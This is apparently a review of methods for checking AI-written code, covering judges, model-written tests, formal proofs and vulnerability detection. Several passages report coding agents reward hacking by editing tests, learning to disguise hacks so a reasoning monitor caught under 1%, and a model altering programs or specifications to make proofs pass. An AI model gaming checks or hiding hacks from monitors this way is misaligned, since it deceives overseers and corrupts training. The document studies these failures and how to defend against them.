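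Judges can also make mistakes when no generator has been trained against them. The Qwen Team asked a model to score entire programs written from a description. It often read the code without running anything. Sometimes it repaired the program before scoring it, or dismissed a failed test by arguing that the program's behaviour was acceptable. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four programs from 58% to 67%, but an even longer set of rules lowered it to 60%.

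### Penalising, discarding or repairing

A developer who catches a generator cheating can lower the reward, discard the attempt or the task, or fix the checker. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared these responses in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They first trained it on examples that included 3,000 hacks, then had it practise on 256 programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as tests that the agent could edit. Because they set out to provoke hacking, their rates do not show how common it is in ordinary training. The last two columns show results on 120 new tasks with unrepaired tests.

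| Response to a suspected hack | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks | New tasks really solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Lower the reward if the agent's reasoning or code looks suspicious | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Lower the reward if execution reveals a hack | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Learn nothing from the attempt | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
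| Repair the checker | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The monitor in the second row read the agent's reasoning and comments along with its code. After 67 rounds of training, it caught fewer than 1% of hacks because the agent had learned to present them as routine engineering. Removing tasks failed because agents found loopholes soonest on hard tasks, where honest solutions were rare, and by round 55 only 5 of the 256 tasks remained.

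When Lu and colleagues repair a checker, the successful hack keeps its reward, so the agent gains nothing by disguising it. A larger model then proposes a change, for example moving the expected answers out of the agent's reach. The change takes effect only if it passes three checks:

1. The task description and the existing tests are intact.
2. The hack now fails.
3. A known good solution still passes.

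These checks also protect against false alarms. If a suspected hack is really a correct solution, a repair to the tests that makes it fail should also make the reference solution fail, so the system rejects the repair. This protection fails if the repaired tests reject an unusual correct program but still accept the reference solution.

Most of the reduction in hacking came from better detection. The fourth, fifth and sixth rows used the same detector, which looks at what a program does when it runs, and hacking fell below 0.3% in all three. The agent learned more with repair, solving 46.7% of the new tasks, compared with 40.0% when it learned nothing from flagged attempts. With only 120 tasks, that difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the evidence for repairing flagged attempts instead of ignoring them is weaker than the evidence for running the code.

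Repaired tests need checking too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a language model to judge whether new tests would block known hacks. Running the tests settled 61 of the cases where the judge said yes, and the judge was wrong in 30 of those. Only one of the seven tasks it reported as repaired had actually been repaired. The second check in the list above avoids this problem by running the hack against the repaired tests.

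Benchmark designers have begun to take similar precautions before any agent sees their tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats an agent's code as potentially hostile, and its designers attacked their own checkers during development. The agent's code runs without permission to alter its own score. On tasks that reward speed, the benchmark checks correctness and measures speed on different inputs, so that a function cannot store its answers during the correctness check and return them during the speed test.

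### When the checker rejects good code

A weak checker can also limit a generator that isn't exploiting the checker's flaws. Developers often have one model write problems, solutions and tests, and then train another model on the solutions that pass. If the tests wrongly reject correct solutions, the second model never trains on them. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) calls this limit the "verification ceiling".

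They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several selections of 70,000 such solutions, always mixed with the same public code. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by three percentage points, but requiring three or four made it worse. The stricter filters had disproportionately removed hard problems. In a separate experiment, a model trained on more hard problems than easy ones scored six points higher than one trained on more easy problems than hard ones. Of the solutions that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts.

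Leike points out that extra computation can make up for good work that a checker rejects. This holds if the checker rejects correct programs at random, but if it mostly rejects solutions to hard problems, sampling more programs produces a larger set with the same bias.

Better tests helped more than additional ones. Tests written to probe the edge cases of a candidate solution improved the trained model by three points over basic tests, and tests designed to tell several candidates apart added another point. Accepting solutions that passed only 70% of the tests also helped when the tests were good, but hurt slightly when they were basic. Correctness still mattered, since training on solutions that mostly passed produced a model three points better than training on solutions to the same problems that mostly failed.

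Gureja and colleagues tested only training by imitation, where one wrong program among 70,000 does little damage. A lenient check is riskier in reinforcement learning, because a generator rewarded for a wrong program will write more like it. The Qwen Team's results also suggest that filtering helps imitation only modestly. Training on about 9,100 whole-program examples approved by a model judge gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples, without the judge, gave 24.8.

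The task itself may also be faulty. Its description might be only a few words long or refer to a private discussion, and a test might require a spelling mistake from the original code. The Qwen Team built a judge that explores the project, runs commands and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. When the judge could see examples and the correct fix, its F1 score against human labels was 91% for clarity and 81% for whether the tests matched the instructions. Faulty tasks were especially common among those that agents never solved, so a task that looks too hard may be impossible. Removing faulty tasks improved training results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

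### Whether checkers must be rebuilt as generators improve

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as generators improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checkers. The monitor's results fit this claim, but they compare a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all, so they cannot show that the updates mattered.

Lu and colleagues provide a better test, because they compared repairing the checkers during training with repairing them once, before training began. Repairing them during training worked better. Some loopholes appeared only after the agent had improved, so an inspection based on the original agent could not find them. On tasks whose only weakness was having very few tests, the one-time repairs fixed nothing, while adding tests during training cut hacking tenfold. This is direct evidence for rebuilding checkers during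 training, although it comes from one small model and artificial loopholes.

A checker can also improve automatically alongside the generator. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a coder and a critic on the same programs, with test results as the standard for both. For each problem the coder writes eight programs, and each program influences the coder's training with a weight of

A + α × ρ × S.

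A is how far the program's test result lies above the average of the eight, in standard deviations, S is the same measure for the critic's score, and α is 0.5. The rank correlation ρ measures how well the critic's ranking agrees with the test results, so the critic has little influence on problems where it is unreliable.

In a simplified example with four programs, the critic scores the two that pass 0.9 and 0.6, and the two that fail 0.5 and 0.2. The tests alone would give weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Adding the critic changes these to about 1.6, 1.1, −1.1 and −1.6, so the coder also learns which passing program the critic rates higher. If every program fails, there is no difference in test results for the critic's scores to match, so this method helps least on the hardest problems.

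Both the coder and the critic improved. An 8-billion-parameter coder averaged 48.3% over six sets of problems with the critic, compared with 44.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic ranked patches better than one trained while the coder stayed fixed. It could also choose which programs were worth running, which reduced the test runs needed per solved task on real projects from 18.6 to 10.7. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains a single model in both roles, rewarding it for the share of tests its programs pass and for verdicts that agree with the known answer.

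Joint training keeps the critic up to date with the generator's latest mistakes, but it doesn't fix flaws in the tests. If a wrong program passes, training rewards the generator for writing it and trains the critic to label it correct. The critic can therefore learn to accept the same kinds of wrong programs that the tests accept.

*Aletheia* found that verifiers trained once on weak generators' code lost little accuracy on code from stronger generators. Those generators had not trained on the verifiers' scores, however, so the results don't show that a checker can go without rebuilding when they do. A fixed checker may remain useful for years if generators improve for unrelated reasons, but it may lose its value within one training run if its own verdicts supply the reward. Developers who train a generator on a checker's verdicts therefore need a second checker, kept out of training, to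 find out whether the generator has really improved.

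## Tests and formal proofs written by models

A model that reads code can miss a line or be misled by a wrong comment. Developers can instead have the model write a check, such as a test suite or a formal proof, and have a machine run it. The machine applies the check exactly, so the main risk is that the check itself is wrong. Models now write valid proofs for nearly all the small programs in the standard benchmarks, but they are much less reliable at stating what a program should do, either in a test's expected output or in a formal specification.

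### Selecting programs by running them

The simplest approach is to sample many programs, run them all, and keep those that pass tests or produce the same outputs as each other. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, sampled up to a million programs per problem. About 99% of them failed the examples in the problem statement. AlphaCode ran the rest on new inputs generated by another model, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. Two other methods of that period trained a separate model to rank the samples. Fault-aware rankers predicted from a program's text what kind of error it would make, while LEVER also used the results of running the program.

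CodeT, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2022, had one model write both the programs and the tests. It grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests and gave each group a score of

number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

CodeT is based on the idea that correct programs tend to agree, while wrong programs tend to fail in different ways. On HumanEval, it raised the share of problems that OpenAI's Codex solved with a single submission from 47% to 66%. But agreement is misleading when many programs share an error. Suppose seven of ten versions of the "/safedir" function use `startswith` and three compare directories properly, and one of six tests tries "/safedir_old/secret". The seven flawed versions pass five tests and score 7 × 5 = 35, while the three sound versions pass all six and score only 3 × 6 = 18, so CodeT would choose a flawed version. Counting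 only passed tests would give the right result here, but a wrong test would mislead that method more easily.

In *Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues use the disagreements between programs instead. Their method has four steps:

1. The model samples several programs and revises each one, using the results of running it on the task's examples, until it passes them or runs out of attempts.
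2. The model writes more inputs, without expected outputs, and the system groups the programs that behave identically on all of them.
3. For two programs from different groups, the model writes inputs intended to make their results differ, and the system runs both programs on them.
4. The model looks at the results and picks the better program.

This makes the model's judgement much easier. Once the model has generated "/safedir_old/secret", it only has to decide whether that file should open, rather than assess a whole function. With this method, GPT-4o mini scored 3.7 percentage points higher on LiveCodeBench than o1-preview, a stronger model. That gain combines the effects of revision and selection. The selection step still depends on the model finding an input for which the programs give different results and identifying the correct one.

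### Model-written tests that reject correct code

To write a test, a model has to choose an input and state the correct output. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well models write tests with how well they judge code in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They used HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with much larger reference test suites, and 2,464 solutions that two Qwen2.5 models wrote. According to the reference tests, 1,560 were correct and 904 were wrong.

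Each model in the study judged solutions one at a time, answering only yes or no. It also wrote one test suite per problem from the task description alone, and the researchers ran the solutions against it. A solution had to pass every test to be accepted. In the main experiments, the models answered without reasoning first.

The study scores both abilities by F1, which combines precision and recall:

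F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision and recall here refer to correct programs instead of flaws. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the checker accepts. F1 is high only if both are high. The test suites written by Qwen2.5-72B had a precision of 95.5% but a recall of 42.2%, which gives an F1 of 0.59.

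| Qwen2.5 model | F1 when judging | F1 of its test suites | Correct programs its suites accept | Wrong programs its suites reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 33% | 94% |
| 7B | 0.85 | 0.31 | 19% | 98% |
| 14B | 0.74 | 0.44 | 29% | 97% |
| 72B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 42% | 97% |

Stronger models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 had F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.93 as judges, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 36% and 44% of correct programs.

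F1 gives lenient checkers high scores, which makes the judges look better than they are. Because 63% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted every solution would score 0.78, slightly more than the 3B and 14B models. The evidence for the gap is therefore strongest for the larger models, whose judging scores are well above 0.78.

Test suites written by the 72B model accepted 42% of correct programs and only 3.4% of wrong ones, so passing a suite multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 12. But sampling more programs cannot make up for the correct ones that the suites reject, because every correct program fails a test whose expected output is wrong. The rejections were concentrated in particular suites. Most suites rejected even the benchmark's reference solution, and these accepted very few other correct programs. Suites that accepted the reference solution rejected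 at most about 5% of the other correct programs.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues examined 164 test suites written by the 14B model. The reference solution passed only 34 of them. Another 15 crashed, and the remaining 115 ran properly but tested for behavior that the reference solution did not have. In some cases, the expected output was wrong because the model had chosen a reasonable input and then miscalculated the answer. In others, the model had invented a requirement. For example, one task was to split a string of brackets into balanced groups, and its description did not mention badly formed strings. The model's suite checked that the function raised an error for such strings, so the reference solution failed.

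Invented requirements also appear in test suites that researchers use for their own measurements. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes checking one such suite against 16 deliberately broken programs. Fifteen failed, as they should. The other rearranged the caller's list, which the specification did not forbid. One test checked that the list was unchanged, but it used a list that was already in order, so the program passed.

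### Discarding or repairing the tests

The simpler of two remedies Chen and colleagues tried is to discard every test suite that rejects a program known to be correct. For seven open models, this filter cut the share of correct programs that the suites rejected from 58–95%, depending on the model, to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites survived. The filter also works less well for models that write poor tests. A quarter of the surviving suites by Mistral-7B accepted every program.

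The other remedy is to repair the suites. If a test expects the wrong output, the system runs the known-correct program on the same input and uses the result as the expected output. For the 14B model's suites, this raised the share that were usable from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites rejected 3.6% of correct programs and still rejected 95% of wrong ones. Repair helped most with suites from Mistral-7B, the weakest model at writing them, increasing the number that were usable more than tenfold. This suggests that the models were good at choosing inputs that expose errors but bad at working out what the program should return. All the 14B model's suites that remained unusable contained an invented requirement that the program raise an error. Removing those requirements as well would have made 82% of the suites usable.

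The rate of false alarms is low partly because of which solutions were used. When Chen and colleagues used solutions from other families of models, the 14B model's repaired suites rejected 7.5% of correct programs instead of 3.6%, and Mistral's rejected 16%. Some tests evidently check incidental features of one way of writing the program.

The greater limitation is that both remedies need a correct program to begin with. Developers can use the old version when rewriting an existing function, but they have no such program for a new one. An example worked out by hand can also serve as a filter, though a much weaker one.

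In one experiment, letting a model reason before it answered closed the gap between generating and judging. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked for all the words that fit. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.67 when listing the words and 0.93 when judging them one by one. With reasoning, it scored 0.98 on both. But reasoning did not reliably improve test suites. On 80 of the HumanEval+ problems, it raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the model's 0.96 for judging. The F1 of GPT-5.1's suites fell from 0.56 to 0.48, but this difference could be due to chance. Both models used a low reasoning setting, so more reasoning might have helped.

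Unlike with programs, the prompt for the word lists contains the whole rule, and a model that reasons can apply it to each word in turn. When Chen and colleagues asked for the rule as a short Python function, even the 3B model scored almost 1.00. A model can therefore restate a rule very well even if it is poor at listing everything that follows from it. Formal verification uses this ability by replacing the list of test cases with a rule that covers every input. But someone still has to find the right rule, and a task description rarely contains all of it.

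### How a formal proof works

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, distinguishes three parts of a verified program: the program itself, its specification and the proof that connects them. A function that looks for a value k in a list shows how they fit together:

```python
def find_first(a, k):
    i = 0
    while i < len(a) and a[i] != k:
        i = i + 1
    if i < len(a):
        return i
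    return -1
```

The specification is that the result must be the position of the first item equal to k, or −1 if there is none. In more formal terms, one of these must hold:

- The result is −1, and a[j] ≠ k for every position j.
- The result is a position r with a[r] = k, and a[j] ≠ k for every j < r.

The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that remains true every time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that every item before position i differs from k.

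1. At the start, i is 0 and nothing comes before it, so the invariant holds.
2. The loop moves past an item only if that item differs from k, so the invariant still holds after each repetition.
3. The loop must stop, because i grows by one each time and cannot go beyond the end of the list.
4. When the loop stops, there are two possibilities. If i has reached the end, no item equals k, and −1 is right. Otherwise item i equals k and no earlier item does, so i is right.

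These four steps cover every possible list, which no set of tests could do. Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. Once someone has written it down, checking the steps is routine work for a machine.

Lean and Verus divide the work of proving code correct differently. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof against the rules of logic. In Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the model writes the invariants and some intermediate claims, and an automated solver tries to prove the rest. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas Verus gives a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

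### How well models write proofs

In March 2026, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported that as a model made more attempts, its programs soon passed nearly all their tests, but its success at proving them correct grew much more slowly. By November, models had proved almost everything in the main benchmarks. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, revise its proofs in response to Lean's error messages. The first three figures in the middle column below are earlier results collected in *EUREKA*, and the VeriContest figure in that column comes from *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026).

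| Benchmark | Best general-purpose model without feedback | Newest result, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 small programs | 19.6% | 188 proved, 1 refuted |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | 18.2% | all 77 proved |
| NTP4VC, 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects | 1.7% | 585 proved, 9 refuted |
| VeriContest, about 1,000 competition problems in Rust | 13.8% | all proved |

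EUREKA produced the results in the last column for VERINA, AlgoVeri and NTP4VC. On AlgoVeri, it wrote the programs as well as the proofs. "Refuted" means that the system proved the statement false. For VeriContest, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, with a limit of 40 official checks per theorem.

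VeriBench (2025) tests whether models can turn Python files into verified Lean programs. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced files that even compiled for only 12.5% of the tasks, but that model is now several generations old.

The table's two columns differ in both the models and the amount of feedback, and each had a large effect. On 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% with ten separate attempts and 48.5% when it could revise one proof ten times using Verus's error messages. Opus 5.5 did much better under similar conditions. On the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten. It may have seen the reference proofs during training, because they had been public since May. Its Lean proofs are better evidence of skill, since nobody had published Lean proofs for these problems.

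Proofs have also become cheap. In the VeriContest run, the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. On VERINA and AlgoVeri, EUREKA's average cost per task, including failed attempts, was under ten cents at DeepSeek's list prices.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because proofs are much harder to find than to check. A model may fail dozens of times to find an invariant, but Lean can verify a valid proof as soon as the model produces one. Failed attempts waste money, but Lean rejects them. This safeguard works only if the model cannot change the program or the specification. When Xie, Pawagi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 both and asked only for the proof, 36% of its failures involved altering one or the other. EUREKA therefore uses a separate tool to confirm that the original statement is unchanged and that the proof contains no gaps or extra assumptions.

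For Rust programs, the proof also depends on an accurate translation into Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original program's. They had to rewrite parts of 27 problems before they could be translated, for example because the translation could not represent numbers with decimal fractions.

The benchmarks consist mostly of short, tidy programs, and results are worse on messier ones. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a system called EasyProver proved or refuted every task in VERINA and AlgoVeri. The researchers then had models write Rust solutions to programming problems and, once these were translated into Lean, write statements about how they behave. Proofs of these statements have to account for details such as numbers growing too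 large for their fixed-size format. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 out of 2,000. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of those that gave an explicit contract for the program. Some of the statements may be false, since a model wrote them, but EasyProver refuted none of those it failed to prove.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be an ordered list, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules this out, but the function could still return a list of zeros. If every item must also come from the input, the function could repeat the first item. A complete specification must also require each item to appear exactly as often in the output as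 in the input.

The "/safedir" function has the same problem. A model might write the specification "the function opens a file only if its full path starts with /safedir". It is easy to prove that the flawed program meets this specification. A model that treats every path starting with those characters as inside the directory when it writes the program is likely to do the same when it writes the specification, and the proof checker will then accept the proof.

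A specification has a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the allowed outputs. Either can be too strict or too loose, so *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of error. Its example is a function that finds the first position of a value k in a sorted list.

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Excludes lists with repeated items | A program that fails on such lists can pass |
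| Precondition too loose | Allows unsorted lists | A correct binary search fails |
| Postcondition too strict | Does not allow −1 when k is absent | No program can pass |
| Postcondition too loose | Allows any position of k | A program that returns a later position can pass |

People are likely to notice the errors in the middle two rows, because a proof that should succeed fails. A prover may even find a counterexample. In 2025, a system from the company Harmonic settled 183 of VERINA's 189 tasks. It proved 160, so it must have refuted the other 23. Those 23 statements were false as written, although people had prepared the benchmark by hand. EUREKA has since proved all but one of VERINA's tasks, so the statements must have changed.

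The errors in the other two rows make the proof easier, so nothing fails. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues give an example from a task in which the model had to write the specification, program and proof together. The program had to find the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program that passed every test, and proved that it met its specification. But the postcondition required only that the output contain two items, so a program that always returned [7, 7] would also have met it. GPT-5.5 wrote a much more complete specification but failed to prove that its program met it, so scoring by proof success alone would favor the nearly empty specification.

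### Whether the gap has moved to the specification

Most of the near-perfect scores for proofs are little evidence of how well models write specifications, because the benchmarks supply them. According to *P³* (2026), VERINA and CLEVER include tasks in which the model writes the specification, the program and the proof, but AlgoVeri supplies the specification, and several other benchmarks supply the program too. EUREKA's 188 proofs on VERINA are also for programs and specifications that the benchmark supplies. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), VERINA and CLEVER were the only benchmarks in May 2026 that covered the whole process in Lean and compared the model's specification with a reference.

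The quality of supplied specifications also varies. The evaluation in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) left out six parts of a large Lean benchmark because their specifications were translated automatically from informal sources or came partly from code collected on GitHub.

The best direct measurements of how well models write specifications come from a spring 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues. They asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and let them revise their work with the help of Verus. They ran each specification on the site's official tests and on inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51–58%, and often failed on problems that they could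 solve in ordinary code. Using more tests, and more varied ones, lowered the scores, so the true rates may be lower still.

On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%, with one attempt at each. Syntax errors, rather than misunderstandings of the problem, caused 72% of the failures (about 31% of all attempts), and a compiler would catch them immediately. Among the specifications without syntax errors, about 83% were right. The rest, about 12% of all attempts, were valid specifications with the wrong meaning. These matter most in practice because nobody would notice them without a further check.

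A model is a poor additional check on specifications. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a model judging its own specifications approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong, a false-acceptance rate of 26%.

For small programs, then, most of the difficulty seems to have moved from the proof to the specification. For larger or messier programs, proofs remain hard, as EasyProver's results show. Models may have improved as much at writing specifications since the spring as they have at writing proofs, but there is reason to expect slower progress on specifications. Lean can check immediately whether a proof is valid, but no machine can check whether a specification captures what someone wanted. Running the specification on examples helps only if someone knows the right outputs, which are what models get wrong when they write tests. Agarwal and colleagues could rely on years of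 work by competitors on Codeforces, but a company that needs a new program has nothing comparable.

People can read the specification instead of the program and ignore the proof. How much effort this saves depends on the program. A specification for sorting takes a few lines, however complex the algorithm is. In VeriContest, though, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33, so a reviewer who skipped the Rust would have nearly as much formal logic to read.

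The reviewer also has to notice what is missing, which is harder than noticing what is wrong. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B lists of synonyms with deliberate errors. The model found 86% of the words that did not belong but only 15% of those that were missing. A reviewer may likewise overlook a requirement that a specification omits, since nothing in the text indicates the omission.

A reviewer can see what a specification omits by looking for a bad program that meets it, such as a sorting function that returns an empty list. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues did this on a large scale while building VeriContest. They collected wrong outputs from deliberately broken versions of correct programs, made more by altering correct outputs, and checked whether the specifications accepted them. This exposed 60 postconditions that were too loose. One of them, for the problem of finding first and last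 positions, accepted the impossible answer [−9, −8]. As with testing a program, finding no faults this way does not prove that a specification is sound.

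## Finding security flaws in generated code

When a specification omits a security requirement, a model reviewing the code has to infer it before it can find the flaw. Models often recognise vulnerabilities in code they wrote, and naming the likely flaw in advance can make their code much safer. But they also flag a lot of secure code as vulnerable, and some well-known results don't show this because the tests contained little or no secure code.

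### A flaw that ordinary tests miss

One task in *Broken by Default* is to write a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them as an array. All seven models in the study tended to reserve memory for such tasks in the way this simplified function does:

```c
int *read_ints(int fd, uint32_t n) {
    int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    if (buf == NULL) return NULL;
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
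        read(fd, &buf[i], sizeof(int));
    return buf;
}
```

The call to `malloc` reserves the requested number of bytes, and each integer takes four. If the computer stores sizes as 32-bit numbers, the largest possible size is 2^32 − 1, and any larger result wraps round to zero and continues from there. With n = 2^30 + 1, the function needs

4 × (2^30 + 1) = 2^32 + 4 bytes,

but the multiplication gives 4.

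| n | Bytes needed | Bytes requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | works |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | works |
| 2^30 − 1 | 4,294,967,292 | 4,294,967,292 | `malloc` refuses, and the function stops safely |
| 2^30 + 1 | 4,294,967,300 | 4 | room for one integer |

A functional test would have to ask for over a billion integers to reveal the problem. An attacker who controls n can ask for that many but send only a few hundred. Every integer after the first then overwrites memory that the program uses for something else, which may let the attacker take control of it. One extra line before the call to `malloc` prevents this:

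`if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;`

*Broken by Default* (Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux) uses an analyser called COBALT to look for such flaws. COBALT turns the suspicious line into a formula and uses Z3, an automated solver, to check whether any 32-bit n makes the wrapped product smaller than n. Z3 returns a value such as 2^30 + 1, called a witness.

A witness proves less than the paper suggests. This one proves only that the line is unsafe on a 32-bit system if an attacker can choose n freely. Most computers now use 64-bit sizes, so C does this multiplication in 64 bits, and no 32-bit n can make it wrap. The line is also harmless if the rest of the program never passes a large n. Blain and Noiseux also tested seven selected flaws of various kinds, and six caused real faults, including memory corruption and a stolen database.

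### Whether models recognise their own flaws

Each of the seven models wrote 500 programs for security-sensitive tasks, and COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500. It had a witness for 1,055 of its findings and based the others on matches with suspicious patterns. The rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks, ranging from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

Blain and Noiseux contrast this 55.8% with the self-review experiment, in which models recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws in their own code. They conclude that models have the knowledge to recognise these flaws but don't apply it when writing code. But the two figures come from different programs. The 89 reviewed programs belong to an earlier set of 250, written by five models for 50 tasks, and COBALT had flagged 64.8% of that set. The 55.8% comes from 3,500 programs written by seven models. Three of those models reviewed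 no code, and one of the reviewers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote none of the 3,500 programs. The study also left out the strongest models of the time.

The more serious problem is that the reviewers were given no secure code. In the earlier set, 36% of the programs had a proven flaw. If 360 of 1,000 programs are flawed and a reviewer catches 79% of them, it approves the other 76. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 640 sound programs, it approves 576 of them, and only 12% of the approved code is flawed. But if it wrongly flags 79% of the sound programs, it approves just 134 of them, and 36% of the approved code is flawed, the same share as before the review. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, even for Mistral Large, which flagged all 17 of its programs.

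Blain and Noiseux also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT, so they benefit from results that make other methods look inadequate. They report that six established analysis tools together missed 88 of the 90 proven flaws, and one of them, CodeQL, missed all 90. This may be partly because a tool that assumes 64-bit sizes would not be expected to report an overflow in `malloc`. They have published their programs and labels, so others can check this.

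*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a benchmark called CoV-Eval, which tests how well models write code and detect, classify and repair vulnerabilities. Most of the 20 models tested had an F1 above 80% at detection, but the detection set contained 477 vulnerable programs and only 54 secure ones. A model that called every program vulnerable would have a precision of 89.8% (477 ÷ 531) and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 94.64%. Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B tied for the top score with exactly that F1. When the models had to choose the type of flaw from a list of 18, ChatGLM3-6B was right less than 4% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

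A smaller experiment in the same study says more about self-review. Each model judged the 324 programs it had written for the benchmark, most of them secure. Mou and colleagues give GPT-4o's recall as 63.14%. That is 149 of its 236 secure programs, and no whole number of its 88 vulnerable programs gives the same percentage. The figure therefore seems to be the share of secure programs that the model cleared, and the other models' figures fit the same reading. Combined with the published accuracy, it gives the missing false-alarm rates:

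| Model | Own vulnerable programs flagged | Own secure programs flagged | Secure before review | Secure among approved programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 27% | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 37% | 73% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61% | 23% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 29% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 8% | 74% | 77% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 94% | 95% | 74% | 71% |

On this reading, the GPT and Claude models had a discriminator-generator gap of 11 to 17 percentage points for security. ChatGLM3-6B had none, even though it scored highest for detection. Llama 3 8B apparently missed about four in five of the flaws in its own code, although Mou and colleagues praise its self-detection. These figures all depend on labels from a judge model that Mou and colleagues trained, which agreed with human experts only 74–78% of the time.

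Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in an earlier study, *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each of 484 model-written Python programs contained a particular weakness. GPT-3.5 was right 43.6% of the time and GPT-4 74.6%. Because 76.2% of the programs were vulnerable, always answering "vulnerable" would have beaten both. Gong and colleagues attribute the errors to false alarms, but GPT-4 raised at most 15. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-4 missed about three in ten flaws and GPT-3.5 about seven in ten. Even so, about 48% of the programs that GPT-4 approved were secure, compared with 24% of the whole set.

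### Why vulnerable and secure versions belong together

A fairer test gives the reviewer both a vulnerable program and its patched version. Livshits points out that in PatchDB, a collection of security patches, most fixes change only one or two lines. The two versions of `read_ints`, for example, differ only in the line that limits n. A model that flags any code that uses `malloc` will give both versions the same verdict, so it will be right exactly half the time, however often it flags code. It also can't score well by recognising risky topics or careless style, because these are the same in both versions.

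The experiment closest to this test is in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It used CyberNative, a dataset with a secure and an insecure solution to each task. The two are separate solutions rather than an original and its patch, so they may differ in more than the flaw. The judges saw 400 secure and 400 insecure programs.

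| Judge | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 365 | 305 | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 359 | 268 | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 352 | 247 | 63.1% |
| CodeQL | 150 | 148 | 50.2% |
| Small Qwen3 model trained on this dataset | 388 | 24 | 95.5% |

GPT-5.5 flagged 91% of the insecure programs, a higher recall than in *Broken by Default*. But it also flagged 76% of the secure ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a program is insecure by only 1.2. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds that a program is secure by about 2.7, but fewer than a quarter of the secure programs went unflagged.

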